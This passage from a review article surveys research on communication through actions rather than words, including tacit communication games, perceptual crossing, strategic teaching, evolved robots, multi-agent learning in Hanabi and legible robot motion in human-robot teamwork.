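Scott-Phillips and colleagues suggest two reasons why far more pairs succeeded in an earlier study by de Ruiter's group than in the Embodied Communication Game. First, the roles in the earlier study were fixed, so a receiver already knew that the sender's moves might be meant for her. Second, a movement in that study could resemble what it stood for, as when a sender stopped on a square to mean that square. In the Embodied Communication Game, a movement such as circling a box had to stand for a colour such as blue, which it doesn't resemble.

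Senders also adjust their movements to the person they think is watching. In *Recipient design in tacit communication*, Newman-Norlund, Noordzij and colleagues told participants that they were playing with a child in some rounds and an adult in others. One confederate played both partners, with matched performance and response times. Participants took longer when they believed the partner was a child, but only during the parts of a turn that conveyed information. If they had been generally more careful with a child, they should have slowed down throughout. Because the two supposed partners behaved alike, the difference must have come from what participants believed, but the experiment can't show how senders adapt to what a real child understands.

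Researchers still debate how much a sender needs to think about the receiver. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (2025) contrasts these games with ordinary speech, where, according to one model, speakers choose words that will surprise the listener as little as possible. In the game, a surprising move can mark the goal. *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* (2025) presents surprise as a substitute for elaborate reasoning about what the receiver knows and thinks. The sender who takes six moves instead of two needs to know only that anyone would expect the shorter route.

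If this is right, people can produce signals in the game without meeting Grice's condition for meaning something by an act. A simple rule, such as "pause on her square", might be enough. But people moved more slowly when they believed the receiver was a child, which shows that they can also take the receiver into account, at least when they have a reason to think she needs help.

### What brain recordings add

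Researchers have recorded brain activity during wordless communication, partly to find out whether people reason about each other's minds as they do it. *Playing Charades in the fMRI* describes an experiment in which romantic couples took turns miming and guessing inside a brain scanner. Regions that respond to hand actions became active during both miming and guessing. A frontal region that researchers associate with thinking about other minds was no more active than usual in either role.

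Another region linked to thinking about minds, the temporoparietal junction, was active when people watched gestures but not when they made them. It was also active when they watched passively, with nothing to guess, so activity there is poor evidence that someone is working out a message. The couples may still have been thinking about each other's minds even though the frontal region showed no clear activity, since a scanner can miss activity that differs little from the baseline. Charades also differs from the Tacit Communication Game because its gestures serve no purpose other than communication.

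Other researchers record two brains at once. *Shared intentionality modulates interpersonal neural synchronization at the establishment of communication system* (2023) used light sensors on the scalp to study pairs as they developed a new set of symbols. It reports that how closely the two brains' activity rose and fell together was related to shared intentionality, the capacity on which Blythe and Fisch's model relies. The sensors mainly covered regions on the right side of the brain, and the number of participants limited the comparisons the researchers could make.

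Two people watching the same film might also show matching brain activity, since they see the same things at the same time. To connect the match with communication, researchers need to compare pairs who understand each other with pairs who see the same movements without understanding each other. That comparison still wouldn't show whether the match helps people understand each other or results from their understanding. If disrupting activity in a brain region made understanding worse, that would be better evidence that the region contributes to it.

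### Informing a partner through timing

Players in the Tacit Communication Game can see each other's moves. Vesper, Schmitz and Knoblich (2016), in *Using Violations of Fitts’ Law to Communicate during Joint Action*, asked whether people could also inform a partner through the duration of a movement the partner couldn't see.

Twelve pairs took part, with partners sitting on opposite sides of a table that had a partition down the middle. Each person had a starting circle and three targets, 20, 40 and 60 centimetres away. One member of each pair, the leader, saw on a screen which target to move to and went there first. The follower then tried to go to the same target. One tone marked the start of the round and another marked the leader's arrival.

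The researchers chose the sizes of the targets using Fitts' law, which predicts how long an aimed movement takes from

log₂(2 × distance ÷ width)

The targets were 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8 centimetres wide, so the figure in brackets was 25 for all three. Someone moving naturally should take about as long to reach the far target as the near one. A follower who heard only the two tones could therefore learn little unless the leader changed the timing.

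| What the follower could use | Clarity of the leader's timing | Rounds with matching targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the leader's hand | 0.86 | 94.1% |
| A different arrival tone for each target | 1.04 | 80.4% |
| Only the time between two identical tones | 2.33 | 63.1% |

Clarity here is the average difference between the times for neighbouring targets, divided by how much the times varied. Leaders made their timing much clearer when followers had no other information, which is good evidence that they were timing their movements to help the followers. Followers in that condition matched the target 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

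The leaders mostly changed the movement itself, although they could have varied how long they waited before setting off. They moved at about the same speed whatever the target, so the farther ones took longer to reach. This is easy to interpret because longer distances usually take more time to cover. In *When Height Carries Weight*, Schmitz, Vesper and colleagues (2018) call such changes to a practical movement "sensorimotor communication" and distinguish them from symbols that people invent.

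Eleven of the 12 pairs did better than chance. In the other pair, the leader's timing was very clear but the follower never understood it, so there was positive signalling without positive listening. Across all pairs, clearer timing went with better matching, but the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.52, p = 0.08).

The main limit is that participants did not have to discover that a movement might be a message. The instructions told leaders to help their partner, and told followers that information about the target could come only from the leader's action. The signalling was also one-way. After each round, the screen turned green or red to show whether the targets had matched, but the follower never acted in order to inform the leader.

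*Modulating action duration to establish nonconventional communication* (2017), the journal article that followed, reports three experiments in which leaders again changed their timing when partners had no other source of information. Clearer signals helped partners more. The experiments also provide evidence that leaders prefer to keep the practical and communicative parts of an action separate. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that leaders changed the movement instead of the wait before it, so the preference may depend on which options a task offers.

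In *Joint action partners modulate the first step of an action sequence*, Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to actions with more than one step. They found that people change the timing of the first step to tell a partner where the sequence is leading. In their second experiment, pairs coordinated successfully when either partner tried to communicate early in the interaction.

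### Finding each other by touch

In the experiments described so far, at least one person was trying to inform another. Perceptual crossing experiments show how much two people can achieve by reacting to each other when neither is trying to inform the other. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart introduced perceptual crossing in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*.

Two people each move a point along an invisible line. When a person's point touches something, they feel a tap on the finger, which is the same whatever the point has touched. Each person can meet three things on the line: a fixed object, their partner's point and a decoy that copies the partner's movements from a set distance away. They have to press a button when they think they have met their partner.

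People tend to turn back when they feel a tap, to find whatever they have just passed. If it was the fixed object, it is still there, and they can learn to recognise it because it never moves. If it was the decoy, it has probably gone, because the partner can't feel anything through it and so has no reason to stay. But if the two points touched, both people felt a tap and turn back, so they meet again, feel another tap and turn back once more.

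The two people therefore spend much more time in contact with each other than with the decoys. This lets them find each other even though neither can reliably tell the partner from a decoy by touch. Suppose someone presses the button after one in every ten contacts, whether with her partner or the decoy. If she has 30 contacts with her partner and ten with the decoy, she will press three times for the partner and once for the decoy. She will be right three times out of four without having learned to tell them apart.

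Some researchers argue from such results that an interaction between people can be part of social understanding itself, and not just something that each person's mind interprets. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) reports this argument. The experiment shows that neither person's powers of discrimination can explain the pair's success. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because the instructions told participants that another person was on the line, and their button-pressing relied on that idea. Two simple programs that reversed direction after every contact would also keep meeting.

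The turning back and forth is a feedback loop. Each person responds to the other's movements, but neither has to be moving with the aim of being felt. They would begin to communicate if, for example, one tapped out a rhythm to show the other that a person was there, and the other copied it in reply. To test for this, an experimenter could sometimes switch off the partner's taps without telling the person being tested. Someone who is only searching will go on reacting to contacts as before, at least until the partner drifts away. The experimenter would also need to compare trials in which the person knows that the partner can feel the taps with trials in which the person knows that the partner can't. A person who uses the rhythm only when they believe the partner can feel it is probably producing it for the partner.

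### Accepting a loss to teach a partner

In perceptual crossing, people gain by turning back whether or not anyone learns from it. In a repeated game, a player may instead give up money now to change what their partner chooses later. Economists call this strategic teaching. In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) looked for it among students at New York University.

In the main experiment, 64 students played two games, each for 20 rounds with the same partner. In every round, both players chose one of three options, and a table showed what each would earn from every combination. In each game, one pair of options formed a Nash equilibrium. Before learning the result, each player also stated how likely the partner was to choose each option, and earned more for accurate predictions.

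These predictions can be used to detect teaching. A player who doesn't choose the most profitable reply to the move he predicts expects to earn less than he could. In the first ten rounds, players who did this chose their part of the equilibrium 62 per cent of the time in one game and 46 per cent in the other, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice.

One player chose his part of the equilibrium for five rounds, although he expected to earn more from another option. His partner didn't respond. He gave up in round six, the same round in which she first chose her part. He then went back to teaching, and from round nine on both chose the equilibrium every time.

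In one game, 17 of 32 pairs met Hyndman and colleagues' strict standard for settling on the equilibrium, and 16 of 32 met it in the other. Many of the other pairs contained a teacher who had given up. One player kept to her part of the equilibrium for ten rounds, but her partner's predictions never changed enough for him to join her. He would have earned 37 per cent more if he had stuck with his own part from round four, when he first chose it.

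Whether teaching worked depended largely on how quickly the partner learned. Hyndman and colleagues measured this with γ, which sets how much the teacher's older choices count in the partner's prediction. The teacher's latest choice has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. At γ = 0 only the latest choice counts, and at γ = 1 all past choices count equally. In the first game, γ averaged 0.556 for players who followed a teacher to the equilibrium and 0.848 for players in pairs that never reached it.

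Suppose, for example, that a teacher has chosen another option five times before starting to teach, and that the partner will join in once she is two thirds sure that the teacher will choose the equilibrium. Two rounds of teaching are enough if γ is 0.556, but it takes five if γ is 0.848. Most failed attempts to teach lasted only three or four rounds, so many teachers would have stopped too soon.

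Provided that players reported their predictions honestly, the evidence supports the view that the supposed teachers were teaching rather than just being stubborn. Stubborn players should have been equally willing to repeat other choices at a loss. But in 36 of the 50 cases where a player repeated a choice outside the equilibrium at least four times, the choice was initially the most profitable reply to the player's own prediction. Among players in unsuccessful pairs who repeated their part of the equilibrium as often, this was true in only 3 of 12 cases.

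Asking for predictions may also have changed how people played. When Hyndman and colleagues did not ask another 20 pairs for predictions, 65 per cent settled on the equilibrium in the first game but only 25 per cent in the second. Neither rate differed significantly from that in the main experiment, though the difference in the second game was close to significant (p = 0.074).

A successful teacher acts to change what the partner expects, and the partner responds, so there is at least one-way signalling. The partner can respond without recognising that anyone is teaching, by noticing what the teacher keeps choosing and adjusting to it, as she would to a machine. These players knew each other's payoffs, which helped a teacher work out what was worth teaching. Convergence became less common when the researchers hid the partner's payoffs or changed partners every round.

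Both players can try to teach at once if they want different outcomes. Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Terracol and Vaksmann in which each player did best in a different equilibrium and a third equilibrium was a compromise. Only 18 per cent of pairs had settled after 20 rounds, and 53 per cent after 30. None settled on the compromise. Players tended to hold out for their own favourite until one gave way.

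This resembles Schelling's tacit bargaining. But a player who gives way may have taken the other's persistence as a message, or may just have learned to expect the same choice again. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some players that their partner's choices come from a fixed list. Those players could still learn what to expect, but they would have no reason to treat persistence as a message or to hold out in the hope of changing the partner's choices.

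## Simulations with evolved and trained agents

A person who sticks to the same choice in a repeated game may be teaching her partner or just being stubborn. An experimenter can judge only from her behaviour and her stated predictions. With simulated agents, researchers can save every version of a policy, inspect how it works and rerun its history with one thing changed. They also choose what the agents can sense, what earns a reward and how the agents learn. A simulation can therefore show that certain conditions allow signalling to arise, but not that it arose that way in any animal.

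### Deciding who leads

In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn (2001) objected to simulations that supply part of a communication system from the start, an objection Blythe and Scott-Phillips made much later. He simulated small wheeled robots whose only senses were eight proximity sensors with a range of just under 5 centimetres.

Two robots started within range of each other and had ten seconds to move at least 25 centimetres without colliding or losing contact. They could cover that distance in just over three seconds, so the hard part was staying together. The robots were round, and their sensors didn't show which way a partner was facing. If one robot drove off, the other might not follow. One had to lead, but in every successful run all the robots ended up with the same kind of controller, so no difference between the robots determined which one would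 lead.

Quinn evolved populations of 180 neural networks over 2,000 generations. He scored each network on 90 trials with different partners, and gave both partners the same score so that neither could gain at the other's expense. In 27 of 30 runs, the robots evolved to solve the task almost perfectly.

He analysed one run in detail. Both robots begin by turning anticlockwise. The first to face its partner drives up to it and waits, rocking back and forth within about 2 centimetres. Once the second robot has turned far enough to face the first, it reverses away and the first follows. Which robot leads depends on how the network responds to the sensors. As a robot turns, a sensor on its left detects the partner first. If the partner is so close that this sensor stays near its maximum for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses and leads. If a front sensor detects the partner before this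 happens, the robot moves forward and ends up following. Closeness therefore indicates to the slower robot that its partner is already facing it, which its sensors can't detect directly.

The saved generations show how this routine evolved. From about generation 20 to 50, the robots drove straight ahead. Over the next 50 generations they evolved ways of avoiding collisions, such as stopping or turning. When two of them met head-on, these habits left them stuck, edging forwards and backing off. By generation 110, some robots backed away after a partner had stayed close for a while. The partner now had a clear path, so it drove forward again and in effect followed. Until about generation 370, this worked only when a robot that reversed met one that didn't. Meanwhile the robots began to circle when they sensed nothing, which made the once useless standoff more likely. The full routine took roughly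 another 1,000 generations to evolve.

About ten years later, Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited*, repeated the experiment with different sensors and a short list of rules in place of the neural network. Much the same routine evolved, so it doesn't depend on the details of Quinn's robots. But they doubted that it was communication, and compared it to a driver who circles the block until a friend comes out of the house. The friend learns to come out on seeing the car, and the two coordinate well, but the driver isn't circling to alert the friend, which would be the purpose of sounding the horn.

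Arranz and colleagues looked for ritualisation, which should have made the rocking movement more exaggerated over time. They added noise to the sensors to give clearer movements an advantage, and gave the agents one or two bits of memory. In some runs with memory, the rocking grew from one step each way to two, but this wasn't a general trend, and those runs weren't the most successful. They concluded that the routine was "at best a borderline case of true signalling".

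The lack of exaggeration is weak evidence, because a movement can work without being exaggerated. A better test is whether selection favoured the approach because of the partner's response. Quinn reports that once robots reversed when a partner came close, behaviour that triggered this reversal began to evolve, which suggests that it did. But approaching also keeps the partner within sensor range, and selection could have favoured it for that reason alone. Rerunning the later generations with partners that can't react to closeness would help separate the two explanations.

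### Lights that reveal food

Quinn's partners shared every reward, whereas Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Laurent Keller and their colleagues in Switzerland studied robots that might benefit from misleading one another. The robots carried lights and cameras and had to find food in an arena. In the first study, the arena also contained poison that looked like food from a distance. Robots that could use their lights did significantly better at the task, according to the review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*.

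In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) found that useful light signals evolved readily when the robots in a colony were genetically similar and selection acted on whole colonies. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved deceptive signals, and their colonies did worse than colonies without lights.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, then looked at information that no robot had evolved to give. In the first few generations, robots learned to find the food while switching their blue lights on and off at random. A light switched at random doesn't indicate food, but robots that have found food stay near it. If six of ten robots are at the food and each has its light on half the time, an average of three lights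 shine there. The area around the food is then the brightest part of the arena, and other robots evolved to head for it. The light was a cue, which is also how Mitri (2009) described it in her doctoral thesis.

Each robot that arrived at the food left less room for those already feeding, so selection favoured robots that stayed dark near food. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after about 500 generations around 60 per cent of the robots never lit up near food, while around 10 per cent lit up there most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to blue light, and another third avoided it.

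The robots never completely stopped lighting up near food. Once most of them stayed dark there, following lights brought little benefit, so fewer robots did it, and a robot that still lit up lost little. Mitri and colleagues found that selection against lighting up near food weakened as the light became less informative, until it only balanced the new variation produced by mutation. They suggest a similar process might explain why communication varies so much within many animal species.

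These robots could stop emitting light unusually easily because their lights had no practical use, whereas an animal often can't feed without being visible at the food. The designers also supplied the lights, so the study is better evidence of how interests shape the use of a signalling channel than of how an ordinary movement becomes one.

### Rewards for influence and for being understood

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its policy according to the rewards its actions bring. Two agents learning this way face the chicken-and-egg problem again, so some researchers add a reward for an effect that communication would have.

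Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing others. An agent asks, in effect, how its partner would have behaved if it had acted differently. The reward is

influence = Σ p(b | a) log [p(b | a) ÷ p(b)]

where a is what the agent did, b is each thing the partner might do, and p(b) is the partner's behaviour averaged over everything the agent might have done instead. Suppose a partner turns left 90 per cent of the time when the agent turns left, and 10 per cent of the time when it turns right. If the agent is equally likely to do either, then p(b) is 0.5 and each turn earns about 0.53 bits. If the partner ignores the agent, the influence is zero.

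Jaques and colleagues tested this in games where agents gathered apples but could ruin the supply by being selfish. Groups with the influence reward collected more in total than groups without it. In one game, an influential agent learned to move only when it was going after apples. A partner that couldn't see the apples could then infer from that agent's movement that there were some.

But an agent can also influence a partner by blocking its way, and the formula doesn't distinguish coercion from information. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) argued that a reward of this kind is not enough to make agents communicate through actions.

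Grupen and colleagues used a related quantity as a measurement instead of a reward. Three simulated pursuers had to catch a faster evader. They could see one another's positions but had no message channel. To make learning possible, the researchers first let the pursuers move faster than the evader and copy a simple chase, then gradually slowed them down. The trained pursuers could still catch the evader when moving at half its speed. Three other strategies failed once the pursuers' speed fell to 80 per cent of the evader's. In one of these, the pursuers had the same training but couldn't see their partners, and they had settled into fixed roles, each always approaching from the same side.

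Each pursuer's move shared up to 0.375 bits of information with a partner's next move, compared with at most 0.15 bits for the other strategies. This suggests that the pursuers adjusted to one another, but the measure also rose slightly for pursuers that ignored their partners, which Grupen and colleagues call "phantom coordination". Agents that chase the same target can move in related ways without looking at each other. The failure of the pursuers that couldn't see their partners is stronger evidence of listening. It isn't evidence of signalling, because a pursuer may take up a position only to intercept the evader.

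Tian and colleagues tied the extra reward to understanding. In their method, Policy Belief Learning, one network estimates the partner's private information from its actions, and another chooses what to do. The agent earns the usual reward plus

α × log (partner's new belief in the truth ÷ its best belief so far)

where α sets how much being understood is worth. If an action raises the partner's belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.9, the second factor is about 0.59. Because the comparison is with the best belief so far, an agent gains nothing by confusing its partner and then clearing up the confusion. This is close to the observer-aware planning described earlier, except that the partner also learns and acts.

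They tried the method on bidding in the card game bridge, with two partners bidding and two opponents who always passed. A bid proposes a contract that the pair may have to fulfil and also gives the partner information about the bidder's hand. Players often count an ace as 4 points, a king as 3, a queen as 2 and a jack as 1, so an average hand has 2.5 points in each suit. Trained agents that opened with "one spade" held an average of 4.5 points in spades and just over 2 in each other suit. After that bid, their partners' estimates averaged 4.6 points in spades and just over 2 in each other suit, so the partners had evidently learned what the bid meant.

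Agents trained without the extra reward improved faster at first, but those trained with it overtook them. Both partners in the bridge experiment used the same two networks, so good understanding between them is less surprising than it would be between agents with different networks.

In a second task, a guide and a listener, controlled by separate networks, moved among three landmarks, and only the guide knew which one the listener should reach. With the extra reward for informative movements, the guide learned to go to the right landmark, and the listener followed. Without it, the listener learned to ignore the guide and wait in the middle. The guide estimated how informative its movements were from what it would have inferred from them in the listener's place, so it didn't need access to the listener's beliefs.

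### Signalling without being heard

A reward for being understood gives an agent a reason to check that its partner is listening. Lowe and colleagues, whose tests of signalling and listening appeared earlier, showed in 2019 that without such a reason, agents can easily end up signalling to partners that don't listen. Their agents exchanged messages before choosing moves in small games with varying payoffs. The senders' messages predicted their moves, so the senders passed the test for positive signalling. But changing a message had little effect on what the receiver did. Messages still predicted moves even when the researchers scrambled each message before delivery, which left the receiver nothing to understand.

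The likely reason is that the same layers of an agent's network produced both its message and its move. Whatever influenced one also influenced the other, so the messages became informative about the moves by accident. In this report's terms, they were cues, even though they were sent through a channel that existed only for messages.

The same can happen with actions. A robot's hesitation may reliably precede a left turn because one part of its network controls both, even if no partner has learned to use the hesitation. Testing whether a partner uses it requires an intervention of the kind Lowe and colleagues recommend.

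### Taking turns to speak and listen

If two agents both act on what they see and adjust to each other, their movements become hard to interpret. Suppose two robots are carrying a table, and each can see only some of the obstacles. One feels the other pull to the right. The other may have seen an obstacle, or it may only be reacting to the first robot's last movement. To work out which, each robot would need a model of the other's model of itself, and so on.

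Losey, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from My Partner's Actions*, avoided this regress by assigning the two robots roles. The speaker moves only according to what it can see. The listener knows this, so it can treat an unexpected pull as evidence of an obstacle. After a set time they swap roles. The researchers simulated table-carrying in 1,000 random layouts, and both robots knew the size of the obstacles. The results table shows the percentage of layouts in which they reached the goal.

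| Obstacles | Swap every step | Swap every 16 steps | Fixed speaker and listener | Both always speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5 | 82.7 | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 54.5 |
| 8 | 92.4 | 43.4 | 53.9 | 30.5 |

Swapping at every step worked about as well as sending explicit messages about the nearest obstacle, because a single movement could fully convey the obstacle's position. When obstacles varied in size, one movement could no longer convey everything, and explicit messages always did slightly better. Messages also did slightly better under noise. With eight obstacles, teams succeeded in 55.3 per cent of layouts with noisy messages and 51.2 per cent with noisy observation of movements.

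Slow swapping was worse than fixed roles. A robot that has to wait 16 steps for its turn to listen may hit an obstacle that its partner saw long before. Losey and colleagues also tested two real robot arms that had to move a rod past two obstacles, each visible to only one arm, and put it down on a table. The arms succeeded when they swapped roles every half second, and failed when the roles were fixed, whichever way they were assigned.

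Despite its name, a speaker in this scheme mostly gives cues, because it acts on its own view of the obstacles. Losey and colleagues describe one exception, which arises when the best plan involves some randomness, such as passing an obstacle on the right 30 per cent of the time. For a simple class of systems, they prove that the speaker should then act no more randomly than the plan specifies, and usually less, so that the listener can interpret its actions. A speaker that varies its actions less for this reason is signalling. The designers, rather than the robots, worked out both this rule and the swapping of roles.

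In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Mark Woodward, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman (2020) trained a principal, which knew the current task, together with an assistant, which didn't. This is an assistance game like the one with the waiter and the robot, except that the agents learn their policies through training. They had no dedicated communication channel, but learned to share information, seek it and answer questions through their movements. For example, the assistant could move in a way that invited a correction, and the principal could respond by moving. Human users could also direct a trained assistant in this way, and did significantly better with its help than alone.

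Of the trained agents described so far, these come closest to two-way communication. Each side's movement depends on what the other has just done, and both sides gain when the assistant learns the task. But the assistant may not be moving in order to ask. It might head towards its best guess and change direction if the principal reacts, as it would if it were only trying to complete the task. To test this, researchers could compare it with an assistant trained alongside a principal that sometimes can't see it. If the assistant made its questioning movements only when the principal could see them, they would be signals.

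### What a hint can carry in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi has become a standard test of communication through actions. Two to five players try to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds four or five cards facing outwards, so that only the other players can see them. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5 in each colour.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. If she plays a card that doesn't fit on a pile, the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, she uses one of the team's eight hint tokens and points out all the cards of one colour, or all those of one number, in another player's hand. Discarding a card restores one token. The players may not communicate in any other way, and the highest score is 25.

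Suppose Ana and Ben have played only the red 1, and Ana points to a single card in Ben's hand and says that it is red. Taken literally, this rules out the other colours. If Ben ignores any other cards he can see, the card could be any of the nine remaining red cards, and only the two red 2s would fit on the pile. His chance of playing it safely is 2 in 9, or 22 per cent.

But Ana had other things she could do, and her tokens are limited. Suppose that Ben expects her to give this hint 90 per cent of the time if the card is a red 2, and 10 per cent of the time if it is any other red card. Inverse planning then gives

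(2 × 0.9) ÷ (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) = 0.72

Her hint has more than tripled his confidence, though she didn't mention the number. If they had a firm convention that such a hint always means "play this card", he could be certain.

The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes full use of such inferences. It tracks what everyone could work out from the cards and actions that all the players have seen. Before each turn, a shared part of the program chooses a plan with an action for each hand the player might hold. All the players know the plan, so when they see the action, they can rule out every hand for which the plan prescribed a different one. Tian and colleagues found that their own method did about as well as the decoder on a simple two-card game. In two-player Hanabi, the decoder averaged about 24 points. Its agents used some colour hints to signal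 that a partner's newest card was playable, even though information about colour doesn't by itself show that.

### A code that designers supplied

*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of hint as a message in itself. Its Implicit Channel Protocol gives every agent the same table, which pairs each message with an action. The sender takes the action paired with its message, and the other agents use the table to decode it. Agents can learn through training which messages are worth sending, but they don't have to learn what each action means.

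With four players, Ana can choose from up to 30 hints, since she can tell any of her three partners about a colour or a number. If all 30 were available, her choice could carry up to log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, in addition to the hint's literal information about the cards.

The most successful version uses a method from puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hats. Suppose Ana wants to send the numbers 3, 6 and 5 to Ben, Carl and Dina. The numbers run from 0 to 7, and each depends on cards that everyone but its recipient can see. She adds them up to get 14, subtracts 8 to bring the total back into range, and gives the hint that stands for 6. Ben can see Carl's and Dina's cards, so he knows their numbers are 6 and 5. He subtracts their sum, 11, from 6 to get −5, then adds 8 to find his own number, 3. Carl and Dina do the same, so all three learn their own numbers from one hint.

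In four-player Hanabi, this version averaged 24.91 points in the best of several training runs. Wang and colleagues compared this with 23.81 for the best earlier learning method and 17 for average human players. An earlier program that searches through possible plays had already reached 24.96. The researchers also tested simpler versions on two tasks of their own. In one, agents with the protocol needed about 8.6 steps to work out hidden digits, while agents without it needed about 12.4.

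These results show how much information an action can carry once both sides know the code. They don't explain how agents could arrive at a code, because the designers supplied the table. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the pairs in the Hanabi table after training and let the agents adjust their play. Some shuffled tables worked better than the original, so the pairs are partly arbitrary, as they are in Lewis's game. An agent without the table would understand only the literal hint.

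### Playing with strangers

Learned codes can also fail between agents that did not train together. Two agents that train together can settle on any convention that works for them, and another pair may settle on a different one. Suppose Ana's training partner read a red hint as "play your newest card", but Ben learned to read it as "discard your oldest". If Ana and Ben then play together, they will make serious mistakes, even though each played well with their original partner.

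Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a successor to Foerster's method, averaged about 24 points in two-player games with the partners they had trained with, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate training runs of the same method. Under these researchers' rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, so a few misread hints can erase all the points from a game. A high score between familiar partners is therefore no evidence that an agent can communicate with anyone else.

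In 2021, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed off-belief learning to prevent agents from relying on private conventions. The agent learns to interpret past actions as if a player had chosen them at random, while expecting future actions to come from a partner like itself. A random player would be as likely to give Ana's hint for one red card as for another, so Ben's confidence in the red 2 stays at 22 per cent. He doesn't play the card until he has better evidence, such as a second hint that it is a 2. Waiting for more hints uses up tokens, but it means Ben can't misread an arbitrary convention.

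Agents trained in this way averaged about 21 points and did almost as well with partners from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues then added levels of inference. A second-level agent assumes that first-level agents chose the earlier actions. Because first-level agents have reasons for their hints that follow from the literal meanings, the second-level agent can infer that Ana probably gave her hint for a purpose. Separately trained agents tend to draw the same conclusions because they all start from the literal meanings. By the fourth level, agents averaged about 24 points, whether their partners came from the same training run or a separate one.

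This recovers most of what the earlier methods gained from conventions, but the strangers in the test had all learned by the same procedure, so they agreed on how to interpret one another. A person who brings conventions from a games club, or a program trained by another method, may not interpret others the same way. An agent that takes hints literally would also miss what such a partner meant by them, even if it avoided inferring something false.

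Later work has tested a wider range of partners. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), Arjun Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues described the game to their agent in text, which let a single agent learn to play in games of two to five players. It could also cooperate with agents trained by other methods, even though those agents couldn't cooperate with one another. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), by Tin Dizdarević and colleagues, still describes coordination between people and AI agents as a significant open problem. Dizdarević's team trained programs on a large collection of human games to stand in for human partners, and released only 3,079 of the games so that other researchers would have to develop agents that can learn from limited data.

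Such stand-ins let researchers compare agents cheaply and under the same conditions. They reproduce habits that people already had when they played, but can't show how a person would change those habits after several games with a partner who kept misreading them.

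## Experiments with people and robots

A person working beside a robot, unlike a simulated person, may get confused, change tactics or decide that the robot is playing tricks. Experiments with people can therefore test two of the theory's assumptions: that people infer a robot's goal from its movements as a planner predicts, and that a robot can infer what people want from their movements.

### Guessing which cup a robot will take

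Dragan and colleagues first tested legible motion by showing people online videos of a robot. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating a path within the limit described earlier made the goal easier to infer, but exaggerating it further made viewers less confident.

The viewers weren't working with the robot, so the videos couldn't show whether a legible robot is a better partner. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. People could start collecting as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

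Each participant worked with three kinds of robot motion, all of the same duration. Two were the predictable and legible paths described earlier. The third, called functional, was any path that reached the cup without hitting anything. Each run had four orders. The third order was the main test because the cups were close together and far from the robot. The researchers measured how long participants took to name the right cup or reach for the right ingredients.

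On this order, legible motion cut the time by 33 per cent compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. On the first order, where the cups were farther apart, legible motion made no difference, as the theory predicts. Functional motion was much slower than both, but Dragan and colleagues chose the least legible of a small set of functional paths, so it represents a bad case.

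Although people guessed sooner with legible motion, their total time on the job was not significantly lower than with predictable motion (p = 0.27). Videos showed that some people who guessed early then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Still, 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion. If the type of motion made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. A small saving is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how large it is.

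Participants rated legible motion hardly any higher than predictable motion on how far the robot could "reason about how to make it easier" for them to predict its goal. They also tended to rate legible motion as more predictable, although it was less direct. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people believed they would have expected whichever motion was easiest to work with. To check, they showed videos to 16 other people who didn't have to work out a goal. In about 70 per cent of their choices, these viewers picked the predictable path as closer to what they had expected.

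People made the opposite mistake with functional motion. Its planner took no account of observers, yet one participant said that the robot had "tricked me" and another thought it was playing on purpose. People can benefit from a signal without recognising it as one, and can see an intention to deceive where there is none. Designers therefore can't judge what a robot has communicated just by asking people whether it seemed to be communicating.

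Dragan and colleagues designed the task so that the robot didn't respond to the person, which let them show everyone the same movements. People read the legible robot's signals, but the signalling was one-way.

### Choosing when to be clear

Lo, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork*, argued that a robot should consider what its partner will do with information about its goal, and not just reveal that goal as early as possible. People preparing tea can use information about the cup immediately, but someone following a guide down a corridor may not need to know the destination until the guide reaches a door.

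Their planner simulates a follower who infers the robot's destination and acts on that belief. If the follower thinks the robot is going to the first door when it is going to the second, he stops at the first and delays them both. The robot changes its path only if preventing this delay is worth the extra effort. Changing it early has no benefit, because the follower should walk straight ahead whichever door is the destination.

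Waiting also makes the signal clearer. Suppose the two doors are 5 metres apart and 1 metre to the right of the robot's path. When the robot is 10 metres from the first door, the directions to the two doors differ by only about 2 degrees. At 1 metre, they differ by about 35 degrees, so a small shift to the left makes it obvious that the robot isn't going to the first door.

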